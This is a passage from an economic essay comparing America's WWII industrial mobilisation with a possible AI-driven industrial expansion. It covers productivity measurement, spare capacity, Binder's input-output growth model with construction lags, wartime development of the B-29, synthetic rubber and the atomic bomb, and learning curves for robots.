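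Part of the disagreement is about prices, because economists need a price index to convert spending on weapons into a quantity of output. Field compares two bombers. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, but it flew further, carried more, and had a pressurised cabin and computer-based fire control. Suppose a plant switches from making 100 B-24s to making 100 B-29s. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the plant has tripled its output and prices have not changed. If a B-29 is worth only two, output has doubled and prices have risen by half. Market prices could not show which was right, because the government was the only buyer.

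Statisticians in the 1940s also lacked the data to settle this, and Commerce Department staff assumed that munitions prices were flat. The government later built an official price index for defence goods and extended it back to the war. Prices fall in that index, so measured output and productivity grow faster. Field uses consumer prices even for munitions, and admits that this is questionable because munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing in 1944. He thinks the alternatives may be worse. For example, by 1944 more than half of the Federal Reserve's production index was calculated from hours worked multiplied by an assumed gain in productivity, so it is no help in measuring productivity.

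The dispute affects conclusions about how the country managed to make its aircraft, ships and tanks, but not the production counts, which don't depend on a price index.

### What falling productivity implies about speed

Field accepts that the US produced extraordinary amounts of military hardware quickly and became more productive at making particular weapons. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) points out that total manufacturing output rose substantially during the war, which is different from a rise in output per hour or per machine. An economy can increase output while its productivity falls if it adds enough workers, machines and materials.

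Manufacturing productivity can fall even while every plant is improving. Suppose a worker makes $100 worth of cars a day. The plant switches to bombers, and the same worker makes $50 worth a day at first and $80 a year later. Productivity in making bombers has risen 60%, but manufacturing productivity is still 20% lower than when the worker made cars. So Field's result can be consistent with Ilzetzki's finding that aircraft plants became more productive as their orders grew.

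Falling productivity therefore implies that the speed came largely from the amount of resources the country used. A forecaster who applies the wartime pace to robots has to show that similar resources would be available, either from idle capacity or diverted from other uses. Good management alone would not reproduce that pace, because the wartime economy as a whole was not especially well managed.

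The hoarding and stop-start production were failures of coordination, so they also support the other side. Field finds considerable evidence that efficiency ranked far down the list of wartime priorities, and *Industrial Mobilization* concludes that output could have been higher still. A better planner might therefore exceed the wartime pace with the same resources. But some of the losses came from the switch to new products, and a planner could not avoid all of those. Field points out that manufacturing productivity also fell in the first years after the American defence build-ups of the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan periods. None of these followed a depression like that of the 1930s, so the early loss seems to come with sudden switches in general.

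Rockoff draws an optimistic lesson from Field's work: if the conversion of 1942 was not a miracle, a country can do it again through hard work and a great deal of money. He has renewable energy in mind, but the argument would apply equally to robots. He makes a fair case that such an effort is possible, but whether it would be as fast as in 1942 depends on what resources the economy could spare.

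### How much slack there is now

American manufacturers used 76.0% of their capacity in October 2026, according to Federal Reserve figures in Asianet Newsable's *US Industrial Production Declines 0.4 Percent Amid Utilities Downturn* (2026). The average since 1972 is 78.2%. Returning to it would raise output by about 3%, and matching the 85.5% reached in 1988–89 would raise it by about 12%. The corresponding rise from early 1939 was 28%. These are rough comparisons between different measures, but they suggest there is much less slack now than before the war.

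Idle capacity may also be in the wrong places. In the year to September 2026, the Federal Reserve recorded growth of 20% in semiconductors and related components, 7% in machinery and 5% in electrical equipment, while paper output fell 3% and printing 2%. Growth rates don't measure capacity use, but an AI-directed build-up would need more from the industries that are already expanding and would have little use for idle printing presses. Bernard Yaros, an economist at Oxford Economics, said in RTTNews's *U.S. Industrial Production Unexpectedly Drops 0.4% In October* (2026) that many of the durable goods industries tied to AI and defence spending were still advancing. A similar mismatch appeared in the spring of 1941, when aluminium and machine tools ran short some time before the average factory ran out of spare capacity.

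Car plants are the exception. Output of vehicles and parts fell in 2023, 2024 and 2025, by about 7% in total, so some plants probably have spare capacity. Owners can also convert plants that aren't idle, as happened in the war.

### Converting plants and building new ones

The time saved by conversion depends on the country. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, while building a *greenfield plant*, a new plant on an empty site, takes two years or more. Conversion would therefore save at least 14 months in the US. It would save little or no time in China, where a new plant can be ready almost as fast as a refitted one.

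These times are shorter than the full build time. Tesla's eight months in Shanghai leave out the planning and permits before groundbreaking and the increase to full output after the trial cars. Ford's refit at Louisville covered 3 million square feet, but it only replaced combustion cars with electric ones. Denain and Rivière think assembling cars is mechanically closer to assembling humanoid robots than most factory work is, but switching a plant from cars to robots would still be a bigger change than Ford's.

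The sceptics are right that convertible plants helped the war effort, but the US still has that advantage. Its large car industry could convert, and this would probably be the country's quickest way to start making robots in quantity. The difference is that in 1942 a war justified giving up the cars. A growth model that lets firms repurpose existing capital also has to account for what they give up.

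### Workers displaced by AI as a new kind of slack

Robot factories might not need many people by wartime standards. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 very large plants. At 2,000 builders each, the plants would take 40,000 workers to build, a small number for a country with roughly eight million people in construction. Running them would then take between 40,000 and 120,000 people.

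The second estimate may be much too low because it is based on staffing at battery and car plants. Agility plans 500 staff for its 70,000-square-foot RoboFab, and at that density 110 million square feet would need about 790,000 people. Denain and Rivière mention that RoboFab implies a number above the car-plant range, but 790,000 is more than six times the top of that range. Larger plants would need fewer people per square foot, so the true number is probably between that range and 790,000. Still, 790,000 is not far below the 936,000 people who worked in American aircraft plants in November 1943. Component makers, chip plants and power stations would need more workers, and the builders of all these plants would compete for the same electricians and pipefitters.

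If AI systems take over much office work, the people who lose those jobs could become a new source of idle labor. The unemployed of 1940 are only partly comparable. Many of them had worked in factories or on building sites before the Depression, and they were already out of work when the war orders arrived. Office workers would lose their jobs over months or years, might live far from the new plants, and would mostly be new to manual work.

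Workers' lack of experience may matter less than it seems. Field doubts that the women, teenagers and older people who joined the wartime factories diluted the workforce's skills, as some economists have argued. Employers prized women for their dexterity in assembling electronics and small parts, and for being small enough to pull cable through aircraft fuselages. Men's experience lost much of its value because the factories were making different things. Denain and Rivière expect most jobs in robot plants to need no advanced skills, so firms could train workers during the year or so it takes to build a plant. AI guidance through a headset might shorten the training.

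But displaced office workers would not bring machines that a factory could use. In 1941 the country had millions of spare workers but had to ration machine tools, and mass layoffs caused by AI could produce the same mismatch. The new workers would be most useful in plants where machines sit unused for part of the day. Official capacity figures assume a realistic work schedule, so a plant that runs a single shift can count as nearly full, even though a night shift could get much more from it without any construction. Once those shifts are full, more workers would add little until new machines arrived.

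## The view that build times delay automated growth without deciding it

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks that slack and slow construction would matter much less if machines could do all the work. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that physical production has always been limited because nobody can manufacture workers. A country gains little from extra factories if it has no one to run them. If robots and AI systems could do every job, factories could produce the workers too. Growth would then depend on how fast the whole stock of machines, buildings and power stations could copy itself. Binder estimates that output could double roughly every year, rather than over decades as it does now.

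If Binder is right, the Second World War is a weaker guide than either optimists or sceptics assume. The United States could staff a new bomber plant only with people who were idle or who left other work. An automated economy would not have that limit, so neither the spare capacity of 1940 nor the skill of Ford's managers is much evidence about its growth rate. Build times would still slow growth, but in Binder's view they could not bring it down to anywhere near today's rate.

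### A growth rate from input-output tables

Binder's evidence comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise again for a war with the Soviet Union. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017 and show, for example, how much aluminium smelters spend on electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

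From these figures one can calculate the *maximum growth rate*, the fastest an economy can grow if it puts all its output into making more of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how. Suppose an economy's only product is a machine that makes more machines, and $100 million worth of them makes $71 million worth of new ones a year, after replacing those that wear out. The maximum growth rate is then 0.71 a year. Because the new machines also make machines, the stock slightly more than doubles in 12 months. Binder's calculation does the same for about 400 industries at once, finding the mix in which all of them can grow at the same rate without any running short of another's product.

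Binder gives the results in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). With 2017 methods and robots in place of workers, the maximum is 0.56 a year if plants keep their present hours and 0.79 if they run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance. The second figure uses a Census Bureau survey of how much manufacturers could produce in an emergency, so it draws partly on wartime practice.

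The price of robots has surprisingly little effect on growth. A $30,000 robot that works nearly all the time and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the round-the-clock growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and output still doubles every year and a half.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from its present 1.1% of output to 17%, primary metals from 0.6% to 7%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Any economy that starts with a different mix has to build up these industries first.

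### What a construction lag does to the growth rate

The *construction lag* is the delay between spending on new capital and that capital producing anything. Its effect is easiest to see in the economy with one product. Let K be the stock of machines and r the value of new machines that each dollar of stock makes in a year. If new machines start work at once, the stock grows at the rate r:

dK/dt = r·K(t)

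With a lag of τ years, the machines that start work today are those the economy made τ years ago, when the stock was smaller:

dK/dt = r·K(t − τ)

Suppose the stock grows steadily at some rate g, so that K(t) = K₀·e^(gt). The stock τ years ago was then smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gτ). Putting this into the equation and cancelling the common terms leaves

g = r·e^(−gτ)

Since g is on both sides of the equation, the simplest way to solve it is by trial. The example here uses a lag of one year and r = 0.71, Binder's round-the-clock maximum in the smaller, 71-sector model he uses for the early years. If g is 0.50, the right-hand side is 0.43, so the guess is too high. If g is 0.45, the right-hand side is 0.453, which nearly matches.

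| Lag τ (years) | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Annual production multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A lag of two years adds only one year to the doubling time. The effect is limited because the lag slows growth, and in a slower-growing economy the stock of two years ago is closer to today's. For output to double only every five years, the lag would have to be almost 12 years, and for it to double every 20 years, about 87 years. If an economy could automate everything and reinvest everything, no plausible build time would slow its growth to ordinary rates.

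The formula simplifies Binder's model, which has many industries and separate lags for structures and equipment. In that model, a two-year lag on structures alone lowers the maximum from 0.79 to 0.49. The drop is smaller than in the one-product case because structures are only about half of the capital. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he gives each industry its own lag and gets 0.68, compared with 0.63 for a cruder version with two lags.

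Build lags reduce growth by a larger proportion in scenarios where AI systems have greatly improved how factories work. If better methods doubled r to 1.42, the doubling time would fall from 12 months to six without a lag, but only from 24 months to about 16 with a two-year lag.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

The table above describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To estimate how long the United States would take to reach that mix, Binder imagines a planner that sets each industry's output and investment every year. He holds net exports fixed and keeps consumption at today's level so that living standards don't fall. He tracks the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow and expensive to add.

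Utilities output doubles in 2.4 years if plants run around the clock and new capital works at once, but takes 4.3 years if plants keep their present hours. The difference of almost two years comes from using existing machines for longer. Construction crews work about 40 hours a week in Binder's data, so night shifts alone could probably raise their output a great deal. These unused hours are slack that still exists.

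Binder then adds a lag of half a year for structures and about five weeks for equipment, which he estimates averages 0.3 to 0.5 years. With this lag, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4. He also varies the share of output that the economy invests, since people may want to consume some of the gains.

| Share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
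| As much as possible | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

He considers four to five years the most plausible range. Investing more than about 70% of output gains nothing, because the industries that make machines and buildings cannot expand any faster.

The lag has a much larger effect here than in the one-product formula. A half-year lag adds about 1.7 years to the first doubling, probably because the delays add up. The economy has to build plants that make machinery and steel before it can use their output to build power stations, and it waits at each stage. Growth speeds up once the right industries exist. With half of output invested and a half-year lag, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

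This slow start puts Binder's forecast closer to the human-run estimates than to *AI 2027*. His model has about 20 million robots in use around the fourth year, even with plants running around the clock. In *AI 2027*, factories make 12 million a year about a year after superintelligence. Binder leaves out the new technology that scenario depends on, but his result suggests that replacing every worker would not be enough to produce robots at that pace.

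The expansion would not need wartime levels of spending, when government purchases reached 44% of American GDP in 1945. In a simpler calculation, Binder imagines investors who put 13% of GDP a year, roughly what the US now invests in physical capital, into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1% of GDP a year, doubling takes about 12 years, only seven years longer, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

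### How much repurposed capital would help

Binder tests whether the planner could save years by converting the country's existing buildings and equipment, worth about $50 trillion, as the car industry converted in 1942. Letting the planner demolish this capital and reuse its components brings the doubling of utilities output forward by a few months at most, even if builders recover an unrealistically high share of the materials.

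He gives two reasons. Most existing capital makes things that people need, so using it elsewhere would lower living standards. And most of the surplus capital in a fast-growing economy would be housing, which is of little use for building factories. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars makes a negligible difference, since such goods account for less than 2% of consumption in his data.

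This does not contradict the wartime record, because converted car plants could greatly increase the output of one product, such as bombers or robots, and still do little for the output of the whole economy. The test also seems to leave out the time saved by conversion, which is the main reason a company converts a car plant. Binder returns the recovered components to a common pool for new building and does not appear to include a construction lag. Denain and Rivière's figures imply a saving of at least 14 months in the US, which could matter a good deal in the early years, when Binder's model is most sensitive to delay.

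### Whether six-month factories could become normal

Binder bases his lags on the fastest construction he can find. He puts best practice for a large industrial plant at about six months, citing Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build, though he notes that most factories take one to two years. He expects robot crews working day and night to make build times close to the best case typical. In the third part of his series, he goes further, removing all time spent on regulation and cutting physical work to the fastest speed anyone has demonstrated, except where chemistry or biology sets a minimum, as when concrete hardens.

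This is the weakest part of the estimate. Tesla was building an assembly plant for a car it already made, in a country that builds factories unusually quickly. The 168 days also cover construction alone. One plant's record does not show that thousands could be built that fast at once, when all of them would need the same cranes, steel and switchgear.

Binder's half-year lag is in one respect more cautious than it looks. Builders spend money gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half the construction time. The lag could therefore represent a factory that takes a year to build, which is already normal in China.

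A year spent reaching full output adds more to the lag between spending and production than a year of construction does, because by then the company has paid for the whole plant. If output rises steadily from nothing to the planned level over a year, the plant loses half a year's production. For a factory that takes two years to build and another year to reach full output, the average lag is about a year and a half for money spent on the building and a little over half a year for the machines, which arrive near the end of construction. The overall average is about one year. With that lag, the first doubling in Binder's model would take between 5.6 and 6.7 years, depending on how much the economy invests.

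He finds that the doubling time rises roughly linearly with the lag. If that continued beyond the range he reports, the first doubling would take nearly nine years with an average lag of two years. Such a lag might be realistic for an economy that depends on chip plants and nuclear power stations, though probably not for one that builds mostly warehouses and solar farms.

How much these extra years matter depends on the forecast. Binder argues that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error" beside that uncertainty. That is reasonable for forecasting whether output will eventually grow many times over, but it is a poor answer for a government that wants to know how many robots a rival will have three years after the rival develops such an AI. Over that period, whether the lag is six months or a year could determine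 if the expansion has got much beyond its first factories.

### Tasks that people still have to do

The results depend even more on the assumption that machines can do all the work from the first day. Binder acknowledges that investors may take time to redirect their money and that early automated construction will probably be slow. But he expects the economy to shift towards automation and machine-making before AI can do everything, which would shorten the transition. He does not estimate which effect is larger.

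Economists broadly agree that full automation would change growth. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then reproduce themselves. They find that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that the number of robots could double in around a year with current physical technology. Their estimate is only partly independent support for Binder's, since Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

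The disagreement is about partial automation. Jones and Tonetti describe production as a set of tasks in which the slowest, the "weak links", limit total output. In their account of past growth, productivity growth would have fallen sharply if the set of automated tasks had stopped expanding, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

Binder replies that workers who lose their old tasks can take up the remaining ones. If people still have to do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before the economy needs more workers. That is more than four doublings, enough to cover the whole transition he models. But this works only if anyone can do the remaining work. If that work includes adjusting the machines in a chip plant, the limit is the number of people who know how, and a former accountant might need years to learn.

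Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on an online forum commented that Binder's work shows such an expansion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables give the growth rate if machines can do everything, but not when or whether they will be able to.

### Changed methods and parts that are hard to expand

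Binder probably underestimates how fast the economy could grow because he assumes 2017 production methods. American companies chose those methods when labour was expensive, so they bought costly machines to save on workers. If robots made labour cheap, simpler plants with more workers would allow faster growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a 1947 steel mill that employs 50 people where a modern one employs five, but ties up less capital per ton of steel. Binder calculates that the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. The wartime generation's factories were easier to copy than today's, if there were enough workers to run them.

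Binder puts the maximum growth rate at between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months, assuming older methods, no offices or canteens, better management and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. Some of these gains are much better supported than others. An automated plant clearly needs no canteen, but his lower limits on the cost of each kind of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

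A part that is hard to make in larger numbers would have the opposite effect. The tables record spending by industry, so they treat a dollar of machinery capacity as able to make any kind of machinery. If robots need a bearing that only a few specialised plants can produce, the model does not show the shortage. If output of that bearing doubled only every five years, robot output could not double faster for long unless engineers found a substitute. Binder also leaves out the multi-year queues for turbines and transformers, because they come from a backlog of orders rather than manufacturing time. Manufacturers could eventually clear the queues by expanding, but the first doubling of electricity output would have to happen before then.

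Oil is the only natural resource Binder expects to run short. He calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the reserves. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lower the maximum round-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and nuclear power would lower it to 0.50. Ignoring construction lags, output would still double in about a year and a half. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable. More batteries would require more capital per unit of electricity, so growth would be slower than Binder calculates for solar.

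## Proven designs in the 1940s and unproven products now

Binder's tables describe goods that American companies were already making in quantity in 2017. These did not include a robot that can do most manual work, and ordering a machine in large numbers is no use until someone has a design that works. Sceptics of the wartime comparison say that by 1941 engineers had already designed the aircraft, ships and tanks, and American factories only had to make more of them.

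Most of what the factories made during the war used proven designs. But the country also brought a few new products into use, and their histories are a better guide to how long an unproven robot or reactor might take.

### What engineers had designed before Pearl Harbor

The Army Air Forces (AAF) fought the whole war with aircraft that were in production or under development before 7 December 1941, according to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Taking a warplane from conception to combat rarely took less than three years and often took five or more, although the AAF tried hard to shorten the process. The table gives the chapter's dates for the main bombers and attack aircraft.

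| Aircraft | Design or request | First flight | First deliveries or production | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 | 1933–34 | July 1935 | by August 1937 | 12,692 |
| A-20 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 | 7,385 |
| B-25 | February 1938 | no prototype | February 1941 | 9,816 |
| B-24 | January 1939 | December 1939 | 1941 | 18,190 |
| B-26 | 1939 | November 1940 | early 1941 | 5,157 |
| B-29 | January 1940 | September 1942 | July 1943 | 3,763 |
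| B-32 | January 1940 | September 1942 | 1944 | 118 |
| A-26 | January 1941 | July 1942 | September 1943 | almost 2,500 |

About 53,000 of these 60,000 aircraft were types that were already flying before Pearl Harbor. Ships and tanks followed a similar pattern. Shipyards launched the first Liberty cargo ship, adapted from a British design, in September 1941, and the army had a prototype of the Sherman tank the same month.

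The sceptics are therefore right that the factories made prewar designs, but this was partly because new designs took so long. The United States was at war for 44 months. If a new aircraft needed at least 36 months to reach the front, hardly any that engineers began after Pearl Harbor could have arrived before the war ended.

Some aircraft also went into production before their designs were proven. The Air Corps, as the AAF was then called, bought the B-26 without first testing a prototype. After fatal accidents, the AAF suspended production until the manufacturer, Martin, had made changes, including a larger wing. Production resumed in May 1942, and the AAF considered scrapping the aircraft twice more that year before better-trained pilots made it a success. Even reliable aircraft kept changing. The Pratt & Whitney engine in the B-24 went through 24 models, none completely interchangeable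 with another.

### The B-29 and its engine

Nearly four and a half years passed between the request for the B-29 in January 1940 and its first attack on Japan in June 1944. Factory construction was not the main delay. Boeing broke ground for a new plant in Wichita, Kansas, in June 1941 and had part of it running a year later, three months before the first B-29 flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012). By then the government had ordered more than 1,500 B-29s.

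The engine caused much more trouble. The Wright R-3350 had first run in 1937, but its maker, Curtiss-Wright, concentrated on mass-producing older engines and never gave it a long test programme. It overheated, its upper cylinders got too little oil, and its magnesium parts fed any fire that started. In February 1943 an engine fire brought the second prototype down on a meat-packing plant in Seattle, killing 31 people.

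*"Battle of Kansas" and the Birth of the Superfortress*, by Ortensie, a historian with the Air Force Materiel Command, reports that only 16 of the 97 B-29s built by January 1944 were serviceable. Workers corrected faults on the production line, but it was hard to pass thousands of corrections on to the three other plants making the aircraft. New B-29s therefore flew straight to modification centres, where mechanics rebuilt parts of them outdoors in the Kansas winter. In March General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, gave the programme priority over everything else. Boeing sent 600 workers, suppliers had to put B-29 parts first, and by 15 April 150 aircraft were ready for combat.

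A forecast based on annual deliveries would count all 97 aircraft, though 81 of them were unfit for service. The AAF had saved time by designing, testing, building factories and training crews all at once. Testing each major feature might ordinarily have taken five years, but much of the testing instead happened in use. Safety officers examined 29 B-29 crashes up to May 1944 and attributed 14 directly to the engine and its related systems.

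Bad management caused some of the delay. Arnold found that nobody knew where missing parts were, and one month of firm direction helped a great deal. But the aircraft that left Kansas still had engines that overheated, and several crashed near Karachi on the way to India.

The AAF also ordered the B-32 on the same day as the B-29, as insurance in case the B-29 failed. The two bombers first flew in the same month. Although Consolidated, which made the B-32, could draw on its experience with the B-24, the B-32 arrived too late to matter, and the AAF cancelled it. An expansion that depended on a single new robot design would risk choosing one that also arrived too late.

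### Two ways to make synthetic rubber

The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build, but according to Field's *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025), no construction took place for much of that time.

The main wartime rubber, called GR-S, was three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Chemists understood the reaction, and companies already sold styrene. Butadiene, a gas, had no commercial use, so companies had little experience making it. Standard Oil of New Jersey began discussing a programme with the military in January 1939, and in November 1940 government advisers proposed plants for 100,000 tons of rubber a year. Jesse Jones, who ran the federal lending agencies, doubted that Japan would cut off natural rubber and did not want to waste public money. He cancelled the programme in February 1941 and allowed a smaller one in May. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, construction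 had not begun on any butadiene plant.

Japan then took control of almost all the natural rubber, and officials raised the target from 400,000 tons in January 1942 to 845,000 in September. Producers could make butadiene from petroleum or alcohol. Standard Oil wanted to use petroleum, which promised to be cheaper in the long run but needed more complex plants and untested processes. The table compares the plants that opened by June 1944. The last column, calculated from Field's figures, divides each plant's output by what it would have made at its rated capacity from the month it opened.

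| Raw material | Opened | Rated capacity (tons a year) | Output to June 1944 (tons) | Share of rated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | February 1943 | 80,000 | 151,190 | 133% |
| Alcohol | July 1943 | 80,000 | 95,380 | 119% |
| Alcohol | August 1943 | 60,000 | 74,800 | 136% |
| Petroleum | April 1943 | 30,000 | 22,210 | 59% |
| Petroleum | May 1943 | 15,000 | 20,600 | 118% |
| Petroleum | February 1944 | 100,000 | 18,180 | 44% |
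| Petroleum | April 1944 | 50,000 | 3,580 | 29% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the plants that opened in 1944, which had only a few months to reach full output. But the alcohol plants also had to start up, and all three exceeded their rated capacity. By June 1944 they had supplied three-quarters of the country's butadiene. The simplest process took about 13 months from the decision to build at scale to the first working plant, while the largest petroleum plant took about 25 months.

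Once butadiene was available, production of the synthetic rubber GR-S grew very fast. PSLC, an educational site on polymers, puts output at 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944. But manufacturers had to blend GR-S with natural rubber for almost every product, and mixing the blends took up to a third more labour. From January to August 1944, a shortage of mixing capacity limited how much rubber of any kind the country could use. Manufacturers could not use GR-S at all in heavy truck and aircraft tyres.

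The Rubber Survey Committee, which Roosevelt appointed in August 1942, asked for no further substitutions in the plans, giving up possible improvements in order to finish the synthetic rubber plants. The B-29 programme instead accepted constant changes and needed modification centres to handle them.

### The atomic bomb

No industry had made any part of an atomic bomb before the war. The US Army took charge of the work in 1942, and physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor that December. The first bomb exploded in a test in July 1945, about three years after the army took over. The project cost about $2 billion, compared with $3 billion for the B-29 bomber. It did not reach volume production during the war, and the country had only a handful of bombs when Japan surrendered.

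Some tests are hard to avoid, as one setback shows. The scientists had planned a fairly simple bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they measured plutonium from a reactor and found that it would start reacting too early in such a weapon, so they had to develop a much harder design that crushed the metal with explosives. They couldn't make the decisive measurements until a reactor had been built to produce the plutonium.

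Together, these cases weaken the strong version of the sceptics' claim, because wartime industry could clearly do more than copy old products. But each new product took three years or more, even though the government would pay almost any price.

### What happens when the product changes

*Learning by doing* is the fall in cost or labour per unit as a producer makes more units. A common rule is that labour per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit takes 100,000 hours and each doubling cuts the labour per unit by 20%, the second unit takes 80,000 hours, the fourth takes 64,000, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, takes about 10,700.

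If the factory switches to a new product of similar complexity and none of its experience carries over, the first new unit takes 100,000 hours again, more than nine times as many as the last old one. The first 1,024 units of the new product need about 16 million hours, where another 1,024 of the old one would have needed fewer than 10 million. The restart takes much more labor at first, but a factory that makes thousands of units soon recovers.

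The B-29 fits this pattern fairly well. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that labour per aircraft fell from more than 150,000 hours to 20,000. If the lower figure applies to the last of the 1,595 aircraft Boeing built in Wichita, labour per aircraft fell by about 17% with each doubling of cumulative output.

But the rule may give too much credit to experience. In most industries output grows steadily, so experience and time increase together and economists cannot easily separate their effects. Wartime orders rose and fell with the fighting, which helped Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) separate the two in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*. Using 152 monthly series on labour productivity and data on the costs of more than 500 military products, they attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience with the product and to a general trend over time. For example, Ford's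 output of one armoured car peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour per car kept falling.

A company that makes a thousand robots in a month instead of a year would not get all the savings that the simple rule predicts, because some of them come only with time. But improvements that spread from other industries don't depend on making one particular product, so switching to a new design would not necessarily eliminate them.

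Field argues that most wartime learning was specific to products that the country soon stopped making. If so, little of it could carry over. Lafond and colleagues describe studies of other industries that found experience carrying over between different types of ship, between two generations of Lockheed airliner, and in two of seven types of memory chip. Having to learn everything again is therefore the worst case, but the memory-chip result is a reason not to assume that experience usually carries over.

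### How settled today's products are

The products an AI-directed expansion would need differ in maturity as much as the B-17 and the B-29 did. Robotic arms are the most mature robots. Companies were making close to hundreds of thousands of them a year in the 1990s, according to Denain and Rivière, and made about 570,000 in 2025. Four-legged robots are newer, but firms made about 81,000 in 2025, and Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics on price by more than 90%.

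Humanoid robot designs are much less settled. Most humanoids made in 2025 cannot do much useful work, and their makers have not even agreed on how to design the hand. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints, in each hand. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. A factory tooled to make one kind of hand would need new equipment to make the other. Humanoids are closer to the B-29 of 1942 than to the B-24 of 1941, and arguably at an earlier stage than the B-29 was, since Boeing knew what aircraft it was trying to build.

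A redesign would also affect the price of robots. Todd's estimate of $10,000 for a humanoid assumes that output doubles ten times and the price falls 20% with each doubling, with no restart. If a redesign erased two doublings' worth of experience, the price at the same output would be nearly $17,000. That would still be cheap, so one partial restart would do little damage to the economic case. Several early restarts would do more damage, because they would come when robots are most expensive.

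Chips fall between proven designs and unproven products. A plant that makes a new processor with its existing manufacturing process keeps most of what it has learned about making chips reliably, but moving to a new process puts more of that experience at risk. An expansion aimed at making as many chips as possible might therefore stay with an established process, just as the rubber programme would have done better to concentrate on alcohol.

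Gas power stations are proven. Utilities have built them for decades, and a buyer can order a turbine model with a long operating record. New reactor types lack such a record. In 2012, China began building a power station with two helium-cooled reactors that use fuel shaped into small balls, and it entered commercial operation in December 2023. The project was not built under wartime pressure, and later units might go up faster. But a planner who needed power within three years would have good reason to choose gas, solar or a familiar kind of reactor over a new type.

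### Whether a better designer needs fewer tests

An AI that was much better at engineering might reach a proven design sooner by learning more from each test. In the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's paper on the industrial explosion, one participant suggested that a superintelligence would need fewer doublings of production to halve costs, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. Someone defending the paper's forecasts replied that it might learn, say, ten times more from each experiment and each unit produced. On that view, the AI would get a large one-time reduction in costs, but each later doubling of production would cut costs by the same percentage as before.

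In the worked example, learning ten times as much per unit is equivalent to making ten times as many units, or about 3.3 extra doublings of output. The AI would therefore need only about 100 units to reach the 10,700 hours that human managers reach after 1,024. At any given output, though, its labour per unit would still be a little under half of theirs.

The first participant thought the learning curve itself should be steeper. If each doubling cut labour by 30%, the 1,024th unit would take about 2,800 hours, compared with 5,100 after the single jump, and the gap would keep growing. The defender asked why the AI's advantage should widen with every doubling. One answer was that people may run out of improvements they can find, while a superintelligence keeps finding them. Another was that good theory can replace trial and error altogether. For example, modern engineers can build a rope bridge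 that holds on the first attempt, while earlier builders may have needed many failures.

Lafond and colleagues cite a study of wartime shipbuilding in which the rate of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. This suggests that the people running a factory can affect how fast its costs fall, and an AI might do better than the best of them. But the study compared only yards run by people, so it doesn't show how much better an AI could do.

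The rope bridge is a good comparison for problems where engineers already know the physics and the materials. Some of the B-29 engine's faults, such as poor cooling and an uneven fuel mixture, were probably like that, and a better designer might have caught them on paper. But investigators traced many of the engine's failures to faulty metal in the valves, which came from the supplier's manufacturing process and would not have shown up in even a perfect drawing. The plutonium problem was harder still, because the scientists needed a measurement they could not make until the material existed.

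The figure of ten is an intuition. Nobody in the discussion offered a measurement, and the defender used it only to illustrate how the argument works. Even if it is right, learning more from an experiment does not make the experiment finish sooner. Todd's price per hour assumes that a robot works round the clock for three years. To find out whether its joints last that long, a company has to either run them for three years or wear them out faster and show that the results match normal use.

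## Supply chains for robots, chips and power plants

A company with a proven robot design still has to buy motors, gears and chips, and the firms that make those parts need machines and materials. If the company wants to make 20 times as many robots, most of its suppliers have to grow too. How long that takes depends on how many levels of suppliers there are and when each level starts expanding.

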